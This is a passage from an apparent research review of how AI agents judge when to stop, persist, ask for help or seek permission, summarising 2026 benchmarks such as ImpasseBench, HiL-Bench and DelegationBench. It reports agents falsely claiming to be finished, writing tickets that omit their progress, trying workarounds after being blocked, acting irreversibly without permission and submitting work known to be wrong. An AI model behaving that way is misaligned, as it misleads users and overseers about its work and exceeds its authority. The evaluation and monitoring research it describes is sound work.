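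The agent mentioned the nine missing years in its message, so it hadn't lost track of them. It failed at control, and also at reporting, since the user had not asked for 1940 alone. It had reason to worry about its budget, because the limit was 100 turns and the first year had taken 66. But it should not have needed to repeat most of that work, and it could have finished a few more years before the limit. The model dates from 2025 and solved 18.5% of the benchmark's tasks, so the case is an example of premature termination but doesn't show how common it is now.

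Newer agents also stop early, in a way that is harder for them to notice. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on updating software documentation after a code change. In 30.1% of 1,267 patches, the agent edited the first plausible page it found and left other affected pages out of date. Unlike Grok-Code-Fast-1, these agents may not have known that anything remained. Searching for other affected pages would have taken very little effort, so stopping is hard to justify unless they were almost certain that there were none.

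### What happens when the harness checks each claim

The current version, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li et al., October 2026), extends the terminal benchmark to 77 tasks and three hours per run. When an agent claims to have finished, the harness runs the grader, and if the work fails, the agent has to continue.

GPT-6 Astra solved 37 of the 77 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol 32 and Kimi K3 17. Across 15 models, 192 of 1,145 scored runs succeeded. On the older workflow tasks alone, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 of 47, compared with 7 of 46 in the first version. But the runs were twice as long and Li and colleagues had repaired faulty tasks, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the checking. Neither version tested a Claude model, and the results don't cover GPT-6.2 Astra.

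Both leading models claimed to be finished very early. The median first claim came after 7 minutes for Astra and 8 for Sol, whereas Astra's median solution took 24 minutes. In runs they never solved, Astra went on to make an average of 24 such claims and Sol 17. Astra was slow to tag finished work as completed in the support tasks described earlier, but those tasks ended with a customer who could confirm the repair. Here Astra had only its own tests to go by.

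Li and colleagues also report that 92% of all claims came from runs that never succeeded. This high share largely reflects how often runs failed. Five in six runs failed, so even if every run had made exactly one claim, 83% of the claims would have come from failures. An agent that faces no penalty for false claims also has good reason to make more of them, because each one lets it test whether it has succeeded. The timing of the first claim is better evidence of overconfidence, since the agent has not yet seen a claim rejected.

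In the longer runs, 58% of the solutions came in the first hour, 21% in the second and 21% in the third. Spending rose from 18% of the total in the first hour to 31% in the second and 51% in the third, because a model has to reread a longer history at every step. A solution cost $708 on average in the third hour, against $90 in the first. These estimates ignore the discounts that providers give for rereading the same text, so the real gap is smaller. But on these figures, an operator should pay for a third hour only if a solved task is worth hundreds of dollars.

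The best time limit depends on the model. With a fixed limit of one hour, Astra would have lost only two of its 36 timed solutions, but Hunyuan hy4, which needed a median of 121 minutes, would have dropped from fourth place to ninth. An operator who has records of how fast a model usually solves such tasks can therefore set a sensible limit without relying on the agent's judgement, as in Hansen and Zilberstein's fixed allocation.

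Continuing can also lower the score. In 65 runs, the final score was more than 0.05 below the score after 30 or 60 minutes. Most of the clearest cases were games and puzzles, in which a later move can spoil a good position. An agent can avoid some of these losses by keeping a copy of its best result, but only if it can tell which result is best.

### Carrying on after the evidence is in

Agents also persist with tasks they can't complete. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced a benchmark to measure this, ImpasseBench, in *Knowing When to Stop*, published in October. They took 102 software repairs and added obstacles, such as a folder the agent had no permission to change. Of the twelve kinds of obstacle, six needed someone else to repair the environment, three prevented testing but still allowed useful edits, and two went away if the agent tried again. In the last kind, the reported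 bug didn't exist.

No simple stopping rule works well when retrying fixes only some errors. An agent that gives up at the first error will abandon tasks it could have finished by trying again, and one that never gives up will keep trying to open a locked folder until its budget runs out.

For each obstacle, Chen, Zhao and colleagues wrote down in advance what evidence would be sufficient to show an agent the problem. A program then found the step at which each run met that standard. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in a folder owned by the system administrator. By its fifth step, it had seen the system block its edit, checked who owned the folder, and failed to change the permissions. Only someone with more authority could help, but the agent kept trying until it ran out of steps.

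Eight models attempted the tasks, with a budget of 80 steps per run. Where the obstacle needed outside help, 98.6% of runs collected sufficient evidence, after an average of 7.5 steps. But the average run then made another 38.9 tool calls, and 33.5% of runs exhausted the budget. The agents could have stopped honestly by ending the run and marking the work as unverified.

Models varied widely around this average. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra never exhausted the budget, although they typically made ten or eleven more calls than needed. Two Qwen3-Coder models rarely exhausted it either, because they tended to submit unverified work. Kimi K2.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Gemini models accounted for nearly all the runs that exhausted the budget. The study didn't include GPT-6 Astra or any recent large Claude model, and the GPT-5.6 results suggest the problem may be milder in stronger agents.

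Chen, Zhao and colleagues blame training that rewards agents for completing tasks. An agent that gets no reward for stopping honestly has no reason to stop while it has steps left, however small its chance of success. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits their results when they made stopping more acceptable.

### Giving the agent a way to hand over

In a second set of runs, the agents had a tool for passing the problem to a human and were told to use it for lasting faults they couldn't repair. Calling it ended the run and filed a ticket describing the obstacle. The table compares runs with and without the tool, but includes only pairs in which the agent collected sufficient evidence in both runs, so its first figure differs slightly from the 33.5% above.

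| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that exhausted the budget | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs that ended within ten steps of sufficient evidence | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Average tool calls after sufficient evidence | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Average step at which evidence was sufficient | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The last row is the most informative because the agents found the evidence no sooner but acted differently once they had it. This suggests a failure of control in the original runs but doesn't prove it. An agent can have evidence in its context without drawing the right conclusion, and the new instructions may have helped the agents draw that conclusion as well as act on it. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the instructions.

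Some agents also tried undesired workarounds after the evidence was in, and the tool made these much less common.

Making it easier to stop occasionally led agents to stop too early. In ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent handed over a task even though the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. Terra's success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, although a drop of that size could be due to chance.

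The smaller Qwen3-Coder model filed a ticket in only 19.7% of the runs that needed one. For this model, Chen, Zhao and colleagues added a monitor to the harness. It checked the tool outputs for combinations of warning signs, such as a refused edit followed by a refused change of permissions. When it found one, it reminded the agent to review what it could still do and offered a partly completed ticket. The agent was free to continue the task.

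They tested the monitor on 102 tasks that they had not used to design it. This time, a script removed the obstacle whenever the agent asked for help properly, so the agent could finish the repair. The monitor raised the share of blocked runs with a proper request from 16.3% to 42.5%, and the share that ended in a successful repair from 7.6% to 21.8%. On tasks with no obstacle, the success rate hardly changed (50.3% without the monitor, 49.0% with it).

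These are large gains from a few fixed rules, but the agent still failed to ask in more than half of the blocked runs. The monitor also checks only for the kinds of fault its designers anticipated. A stalled research project, for example, produces no refused edit for it to detect.

An agent that stops at the right time can still leave a poor account of its work. GPT-5.6 Terra judged 3,149 tickets without being told which model wrote each one. It found that 99.7% fully described the obstacle, but 35.7% didn't fully describe what the agent had already changed or tested. The person taking over would have to work that out from the trajectory. Terra rated its own tickets highest, so the comparison between models may be biased, but models from several families wrote tickets with incomplete progress reports.

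### Searching on with a source judged useless

ImpasseBench shows what evidence an agent had seen, but not how the agent judged it. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, October 2026) examined that judgment. Seven agents answered factual questions by searching a small collection of texts, with at most eight actions per question. In some runs the search tool failed and returned paragraphs about unrelated subjects. After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the copy whether the result was useful. The original agent never saw this question, so the question couldn't change what the agent did next.

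Every model whose judgements the researchers recorded called the failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. But five of the seven agents rarely stopped searching to give an answer after five useless results in a row, doing so on at most 7% of questions. The other two did so more often, though Claude Sonnet 5 still used up its budget on many questions.

Stopping would often have helped, because the models could sometimes answer from memory. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached five useless results on each of 284 questions. When the harness forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 of these questions right, but it answered only one when it could choose.

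The models' estimates of their own chances don't explain this well. Zhang, Wan and colleagues also asked copies of three small models how likely they were to succeed if they answered now and if they continued, the two quantities Russell and Wefald's rule compares. Llama-3.1-8B rated answering now as the better option at 595 points, but it answered at only 32 of them. The models in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment did act on their forecasts, perhaps because they stated each one just before deciding.

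The agents may have kept searching because the basic prompt mentioned neither the limit of eight actions nor that an unanswered question counted as wrong. So the researchers added both facts and a running count of the actions left. The small models then answered much more often, but mostly with their last action. When the researchers doubled the limit, these models waited until the sixteenth action to answer, using about twice as many searches with no gain in accuracy.

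Such an agent can look as if it responds to evidence, because more useless results have piled up by the time it stops. To rule this out, the researchers compared runs at the same step:

Δ = P(answer, if every result so far seemed useless) − P(answer, if the latest seemed useless but an earlier one seemed useful).

An agent's Δ score is 0 if it stops based on how long it has run, and above 0 if it stops because of an unbroken series of bad results. The four open models scored between −0.11 and −0.02 without extra help. A negative score doesn't always indicate a mistake, since an agent that has found something useful has more reason to answer. But in a separate analysis that accounted for this, another useless result made the three small models, if anything, slightly less likely to stop.

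Giving the agents more instructions or information helped only partly. When told in writing to answer after five useless results in a row, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B sometimes did so, while two smaller Qwen models answered early regardless of what they had found. The three small models were also shown a running count of useless results, but they didn't use it to decide when to stop. Turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode raised the share of questions it answered from memory when the tool was broken from 11% to 97%. But it also answered too early when the tool recovered after two failures, answering 47% of questions before seeing any real results.

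Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that partly followed the evidence without prompting. At the same step, it was 12 percentage points more likely to answer if the tool had failed from the start than if it had started failing at the third result. This may mean stronger models handle the decision better, but the test used only 100 questions.

Enforcing the rule in the harness worked more reliably. After five consecutive results that the agent had judged useless, the harness removed every option except answering. Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate, averaged over six patterns of failure and recovery, rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, and the four open models improved by smaller amounts. Doubling the budget no longer changed when the agents stopped. These models judged their results well enough but had lacked a mechanism for acting on those judgements.

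A simple program that counted how many words a result shared with the question did about as well as the agents' own judgement. This was easy because the failed results were about a different subject. When the researchers instead used misleading paragraphs on the right subject, the agents' judgements became less accurate. They called between 76% and 97% of these paragraphs useless, but still seldom acted on those judgements.

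The limit of five failures also suits this experiment in particular. In most of the tests, a tool that was going to recover did so within three failures. In another test, where recovery took longer, the rule sometimes forced an answer just before the tool began to work again. An operator using a real search engine would have to choose a different number, based on how often and how quickly that engine recovers.

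## Deciding when to ask for help

An agent can ask a person for help instead of carrying on or stopping. The agent moving the database might ask for information, such as which of two customer tables is current. It might also ask for permission to delete the old copies, even though it knows how to delete them. If the old server's disk fails, it can only hand the task over to someone who can replace the disk. Agents often fail to hand tasks over unprompted, but a tool for doing so helped most of the agents that Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested on ImpasseBench.

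Agents' requests for help need different replies depending on what the agent needs to know. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) answered every question from agents with "Yes, go ahead with that action." The agents went ahead after 117 of 120 requests for permission alone, but after only a third of their questions about timing, where a yes doesn't settle, for example, whether to send an email now or on Monday.

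### When a question is worth its cost

Let *p* be the agent's chance of success without asking, *L* the cost of failure and *c* the cost of the question, including the person's time. If the answer is sure to resolve the problem, asking pays when

(1 − *p*) · *L* > *c*.

Suppose an agent loses 10 points if it fails and 2 points if it asks a question. If its chance of success is 60%, it loses 4 points on average by going ahead, so it should ask. But if it believes its chance is 90%, it expects to lose only 1 point and goes ahead, losing 2 more points on average than if it had asked. Asking is better whenever the chance of success is below 80%, so if the agent had estimated its chance at 75%, it would have been overconfident but still correctly asked.

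Always asking for help is also a failure. Suppose an agent loses 10 points for failing a task and 2 points for asking for help, which always prevents failure. Without help, it has a 60% chance of success on half of its tasks and a 95% chance on the other half. It loses an average of 2.25 points per task if it never asks, 2 if it always asks, and 1.25 if it asks only about the harder tasks. Always asking also leaves all the judging to the person, which defeats much of the purpose of delegating.

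Questions cause more delay when one person supervises several agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two coding agents that need the same person at the same time. One asks which time zone defines a business day, and the other asks whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. If the first agent could have found the time zone in old records, its question needlessly delays the second agent.

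But searching the records is worthwhile only up to a point. Suppose they contain the answer with probability *r*, and each search finds it with probability *a* if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

*ra*(1 − *a*)ᵏ / (1 − *r* + *r*(1 − *a*)ᵏ).

With *r* at 60% and *a* at 50%, this chance falls from 30% to 21%, 14% and then 8%. Wang, Liu and Wang also show that an agent with other work to do may benefit from asking early, because it can continue that work while the person answers. So the right time to ask depends on more than the agent's uncertainty.

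The simple rule also assumes that the answer resolves the problem. If an answer would raise the chance of success only from *p* to *p*′, asking is worthwhile when (*p*′ − *p*) · *L* > *c*. An agent whose chance would rise from 60% to 75% gains 1.5 points from the answer, which is less than *c*. The agent's chance may be low because the task is hard, and in that case the user may have nothing useful to tell it.

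Answers can also come too late to help. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta et al., 2026) found that answers about a task's goal lost nearly all their value once the agent was 10% of the way through the task, while answers about its inputs stayed useful until about halfway. Agents that waited until after the midpoint to ask did worse than agents that never asked.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help (2026)* applies the same kind of comparison to a weaker model that can pass its task to a stronger one. It proves a bound that relates the method's success to how well calibrated the weaker model's beliefs are, and in its simulations the method fails when those beliefs are poorly calibrated.

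When deciding whether to ask for permission, an agent should estimate the chance that the user would object. Even if it is certain that it can delete a file, it may still need to ask first.

### HiL-Bench and ASK-F1

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, April 2026) measured whether agents notice missing information and ask for it. Annotators took 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 150 from BIRD, in which a model turns plain-language questions into database queries, and put three to five gaps into each task. Some gaps were missing facts, such as the meaning of "quick" in a question about "quick pit stops". Others were ambiguities, such as which countries count as the Middle East, or contradictions, such as a request about northern California schools that named southern ones.

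The answers existed only in a separate file. The annotators rejected any gap that an experienced developer could fill with a standard default, such as a usual port number. They kept a task only if reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without asking, and at least one model passed it close to 90% of the time when given all the answers.

Many gaps became apparent only during the work. On the query tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description and a way to ask questions.

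Agents asked for help by calling a tool named `ask_human()`. An older language model, Llama 3.3 70B, played the human by comparing each question with the list of gaps. If the question was about one of the gaps, the tool returned the answer. Otherwise, it returned "irrelevant question".

Trinh and colleagues scored the questions with a measure they call ASK-F1. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a gap, recall is the share of gaps that the agent's questions resolve, and ASK-F1 is their harmonic mean:

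ASK-F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

ASK-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low. An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%. Its ASK-F1 is 14.5%, whereas an ordinary average would be 44%.

With complete information, the four models in the main test solved 75–89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide whether to ask for help, they solved 4–24%. The table gives the results for each kind of task.

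| Model | Queries, complete information | Queries, must ask | Software, complete information | Software, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

These drops make the agents' questions look worse than they were, because an agent passes only if it fills every gap. If an agent finds each of four gaps 61% of the time, independently, it finds all four in 14% of runs and has a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 had a recall of 61% on the query tasks and solved 39% of them, so missed gaps could account for nearly all of its failures there, even though it found most gaps.

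The models failed in different ways. The GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task and found at most 27% of the gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per query task, but only 36% of them targeted a gap. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best ASK-F1 on query tasks, at 57.5%, but only 26% of its questions on software tasks targeted a gap.

Opus also sometimes submitted work despite explicit evidence that the result was wrong, although it could have asked for help. This happened in 8 of the 20 failures on query tasks that a judge model classed as pursuing the wrong objective or making up information. These were failures of control, whereas the GPT models mostly seem not to have detected the gaps.

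### Newer models on HiL-Bench

Newer models do much better. On Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Meta's Muse Wonder ranked first in December 2026 with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 59.0%, while GPT-5.3-Codex came last with 4.3%. The leaderboard doesn't specify what the scores measure, but they are consistent with the share of tasks solved within three attempts.

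Some older models score higher on the leaderboard than in the paper (Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.3% instead of 24%), so the test conditions may have changed. The best score has doubled even when measured against the higher figure.

The paper's conclusion that no frontier model recovers more than a fraction of the performance it achieves with complete information is therefore probably out of date. Some of the remaining failures may be unrelated to asking, since the older models failed 11–25% of the tasks even with complete information. But the ranking doesn't show how many needless questions the newer models ask, and a model could have improved its success rate partly by asking more of them.

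### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, to ask better questions. They trained it on 120 tasks of one kind and tested it on 30 new tasks of each kind. The model earned 0.3 points for a question that addressed a gap and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each run, it earned up to 1 more point, depending on the share of gaps it had found.

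On new tasks of the kind it had trained on, the model improved in both precision and recall, and it solved more of them. A model trained only on database queries also asked better questions about software, as measured by ASK-F1, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller than on the kind of task it had trained on.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve, but it may mainly have become more willing to ask. In a task with four gaps, finding one more gap adds 0.25 points at the end, so asking a question raises the expected score if its chance of finding a new gap is above about 15%. Because every HiL-Bench task contains at least three gaps, the model never had to learn that some tasks need no questions. The rise in precision suggests that it wasn't just guessing, but testing it on tasks without gaps would show whether it had learned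 when not to ask.

### Separating an unclear request from a hard task

An agent can't tell from a single confidence score whether asking would help. If it is 50% confident about buying a shirt, it should ask a question if it is unsure because the user forgot to mention the size, but not if it is unsure because the shop has hundreds of similar shirts.

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (June 2026), Matsnev asked agents at each step for their confidence in the next action and, as a second number, their request uncertainty. Request uncertainty ran from 0 for a fully specified request to 1 for one with critical details missing. Matsnev instructed the agents to ask for clarification whenever it reached 0.5.

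Matsnev tested this with GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B on a simulated shop and the household game ALFWorld, after deleting details from half of the requests. For example, "Put a mug somewhere" no longer named the destination. The score was again an F1, this time for whether the agent asked on the incomplete tasks and not on the complete ones.

| Average over five models | One confidence score | Two separate scores |
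|---|---|---|
| F1, household tasks | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| F1, shopping tasks | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Correct decisions to ask or not, household | 58% | 68% |
| Correct decisions to ask or not, shopping | 32% | 49% |

Separating the scores helped, but the results are still poor. When half of the requests are incomplete, an agent that always asks has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 0.67. The new method scores barely above that in the household game and well below it in the shop, where its decisions are no better than chance.

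The extra reporting may also have distracted the agents from the task. Across Matsnev's five benchmarks, success fell from 28.6% with one score to 27.0% with two. In the runs Matsnev read that failed only with the new method, the agents often spent much of their reasoning debating whether the request was clear. The 1.6-point drop could be chance, but GPT-5.1's success on a set of simulated websites fell much further, from 32.1% to 19.2%.

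### Asking for permission

Pochampally's DelegationBench mainly tests whether agents ask before acting when they lack clear authority. If a user asks an agent to clean up generated files, the agent can reasonably move a thumbnail to the trash, but it should probably ask before deleting it permanently. In matched pairs of scenarios like this, all ten models were less likely to act when they couldn't undo the action, by 17 to 63 percentage points.

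GPT-5.6 Sol chose to act in 55% of the cases where most human annotators would have held back, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 40%. Both models also held back in about 20% of the cases where the annotators would have acted. The annotators were three computer science students who often disagreed, so their judgments are only a rough standard for evaluating the models' choices.

Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with tools. Every model asked less often than it had when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had chosen to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements, but stopped to ask the user in only 4.2% of the tasks.

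This looks like a failure to act on good judgement, though other differences between the settings could also explain it. The judging prompt showed the model a specific action and listed asking for permission as an option. In the tool tasks, the model had to devise the action itself and the prompt didn't mention permission, so asking for it may never have come up in the model's reasoning.

### How often agents ask in real use

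Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. According to Cosmic, a software company that wrote about the study, Claude asked a question in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and users interrupted it in 7.1%. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop.

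Anthropic takes Claude's more frequent questions on complex tasks as a sign that it is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty. But an agent that asked about a fixed share of its decisions, chosen at random, would also ask more often on complex tasks, because they contain more decisions. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that product features such as a mode for planning before acting may affect how often it asks.

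When Claude stopped on its own, 35% of the time it was to offer the user a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request, 12% to get missing credentials or access, and 11% to get approval. When users interrupted Claude, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Claude probably should have asked for help before some of those interruptions. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, and Claude itself classified the reasons.

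An agent can also ask a question as a way of trying to finish. *Ask, Don't Equip (2026)* examines Claude Code sessions from one project to make low-level code run faster. The agent asked the human 35 structured questions, and 24 of them included an option to stop or accept the current state. The large speedups that the study traces came after the human asked a question that pointed the agent to another part of the system or rejected a limit it had claimed. None came after the human supplied a missing fact. The agent's main problem in that project was that it thought it had finished, and it didn't know to ask whether it had.

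### Have agents learned not to ask?

Low asking rates may reflect training and instructions rather than poor self-assessment. Many agents train on tasks that have complete instructions and nobody to answer questions. Asking a question then wastes a step, while a guess with even a small chance of being right can earn a reward. An agent could learn to guess even when it detects that information is missing.

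Qwen3 32B asked better questions after training that rewarded good questions. In Pochampally's tests, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose correctly between acting and asking at least 97% of the time when a written policy determined which was right. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, which may be one reason Claude Code asks as often as it does.

Instructions to work alone can't explain the HiL-Bench results, though. According to Scale Labs, the system prompt told every agent that a knowledgeable human was available and that it should use the tool to ask for information it couldn't find itself. The older models still missed most of the gaps in the software tasks.

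A habit of working alone doesn't explain the quality of the agents' questions either. An agent that recognised every gap but was reluctant to interrupt would ask few questions, and nearly all of them would be relevant. GPT-5.3-Codex asked few questions, but only about 55% of them matched a gap. Some of the rest may have been sensible questions that the simulated human rejected as too broad. But Claude Opus 4.6 was willing to ask, averaging 4.7 questions per software task, which was more than the average number of gaps, and it still found only about a third of the gaps because it mostly didn't know what it was missing.

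## Research tasks with no automatic check on success

On an open-ended task, an agent has to decide what counts as success as well as achieve it. An agent asked to find something new about a training method, for example, must judge how new the finding has to be and how much data it needs. Suppose an agent studying why customers leave a chain of shops decides that one month's records from one branch are enough. It checks its calculations, finds no errors and truthfully reports that it has met its target. Checking the work against that target more carefully wouldn't help, because the mistake was in the target itself.

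Peer review is the usual way to judge research that can't be checked automatically, but it is unreliable. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to blind peer review, in which reviewers don't know who wrote a paper, but a developer can submit many papers and mention only the ones that were accepted.

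### Giving an agent the question behind an unpublished paper

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that wasn't yet public, then had the paper's own authors, who had already spent months on the question, grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders know the subject better than most reviewers would.

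The research tasks were based on two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first, called Personas, examines whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The second, TabPFN, concerns models that make predictions from tables of data. These models become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the old. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy had really dropped, without knowing the correct answers for the new data.

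Claude Opus 4.8 worked on both questions in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. Each agent had a virtual machine, access to the open web, $3,000 in credits for running the model and further credits for GPUs. It had five days to finish and could check its time and spending at any moment. When the agents handed in drafts that their own reviewer had rated "Weak Reject", Kirgis and colleagues gave them a sixth day. The researchers also fixed a bug in the harness and asked for a more readable rewrite, but didn't help with the research itself.

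Both authors rejected the results. The Personas paper scored 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper scored 1. David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, called the experiments "bizarre" and thought the agent had made its choices after seeing the results. Viet Nguyen objected mainly to the TabPFN paper's logic. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the prediction model, found that none of them worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen respected only one result, an alarm that beat two published methods on artificial data. Its AUROC was 0.76 there but only 0.60 on real changes in data, where the agent hadn't compared it with those methods.

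The engineering went much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their own computing set-up, including four rented GPU machines that kept crashing because of a missing directory. Most of the colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors, but neither did. Both reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

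### Which of the failures were failures of monitoring

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found five recurring failures, which don't all have the same cause: poor judgement of what research is worth publishing, uncreative responses to criticism, failure to backtrack, poor awareness of resources, and drift from instructions.

An agent that misjudges the standard its work must meet has failed to monitor itself. The Personas agent set aside about 42 hours to explore three methods. It tried one, saw some encouraging results, dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. It then built the paper on five traits it chose, such as "cheerful" and "verbose". It trained a model on text full of words typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting such words in the model's output. Africa pointed out that this could be circular. A researcher who saw how little such a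 test establishes would have had a reason to keep exploring.

The agents also misjudged how much more work their remaining time and credits allowed, though they had access to all the figures they needed. The Personas agent used just over a third of its credits for running the model, and the TabPFN agent used about 40%. One of them declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the agents learned from human writing how much work fits into an hour, whereas an agent can reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon. This is consistent with the results of Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, whose agents usually overestimated how much time they would need.

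Unspent money doesn't prove bad judgement, however, if further work wouldn't have improved the paper. Kirgis and colleagues think more time would have produced a longer paper with the same faults. If so, the leftover budget did little harm on its own, and the main problem was that the agents had run out of useful things to try.

Failure to backtrack looks more like a failure of control. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and abandoned all of them within fourteen hours, with more than 100 hours left. It spent the rest of the run on a paper arguing that what it had been asked to build could not exist. It could have started again using subagents with no knowledge of the failed attempts, but it rarely did, although it used subagents for other jobs.

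Monitoring played a part even here. Nguyen's experience confirms that the signals the agent tried don't work, so the agent was right to drop them. Its mistake was concluding that nothing else would work either. Given that belief, writing a paper on the negative result was a sensible next step. The instructions also required a paper and gave no option to submit nothing.

Uncreative responses to criticism fit neither category well. An agent may know that its data are too thin and be ready to act on that, yet fail to think of a better experiment. This is a lack of research ability, which more accurate self-assessment wouldn't fix. In a progress report, Africa wrote that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

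Drift from instructions could be a memory problem, in which the harness drops a rule while compressing the history, or a control problem, in which the rule is still in the context but the agent fails to act on it. The agents acknowledged the length limits early on, then exceeded them. Each had one paid credit for refine.ink, the strongest of the outside review tools, but only one agent used it. They were also supposed to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent declared the exploration sufficient. Kirgis and colleagues attribute the drift at least partly to the compression.

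### Reviews that found the faults

Each agent could send its paper to a subagent that saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form. This reviewer never recommended acceptance. Its ratings, usually "Weak Reject", were somewhat more lenient than the experts', but it found many of the same faults. It described the Personas traits as "the friendliest possible case". It also raised the same objection as Nguyen to the TabPFN agent's sweeping conclusion, writing that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage".

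The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. This made the papers more honest but no more interesting, and eventually harder to read. In the last review of the Personas paper, the reviewer complained of "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers". The agents had evidence in their context that their approach wasn't working but continued with it, like the agents in ImpasseBench that kept trying to edit a locked folder.

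The agents may not have grasped how bad the evidence was. The reviews listed fatal flaws next to trivial ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. The agents could also consult outside review tools, and the most lenient, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports as important context, although every review from their own subagent had recommended rejection.

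The subagent's repeated rejections aren't strong evidence that it was a good judge, either. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record. This is a real concern, because GPT-6 Astra often rejected correct work in the BOBA study. The overlap between the subagent's specific objections and the experts' is more persuasive than the verdicts, because a reviewer that rejects at random wouldn't repeatedly give the same reasons as the experts.

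The agents were evidently able to describe their weak research accurately, even though they could not improve it. When they submitted their first drafts, they stated that their own review had resulted in a "Weak Reject" and listed what they would do with more time. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a result look better. In five cases a subagent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught every one before the final draft.

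### A second model, and the limits of two papers

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's harness, to find out whether OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 had caused the earlier failures. If the agent stopped early, the harness had another copy of the model review the paper, gave the agent the review and restarted the work. The run again produced underpowered experiments and no new contribution. The agent did find a real dataset, whereas the Opus agent had relied mostly on artificial changes.

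Sol made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. Most of the money had gone by the time it began to test one idea at scale, and only a few hundred dollars remained for writing. So the agents don't all underspend. The harness may explain part of the difference, since it prevented Sol from stopping while it had time and money left.

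The study consists of only five runs on two questions, and two of the runs were pilots. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. In an aside marked as unsuitable for a real review, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which a blind reviewer could not have held against it. The reviewers also coauthored the shadow evaluation study, and some of its leaders disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. Such biases could easily turn a borderline paper into a reject, but they are a poor explanation for faults that the agents' own reviewers had already identified.

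A harness with tighter constraints could also fix some of the failures, according to a view reported in Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese republication of a *Nature* news report on the study. Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 the logs of the pilot runs and asked it to improve their harness, but it made broad changes based on single examples and didn't fix the underlying problems.

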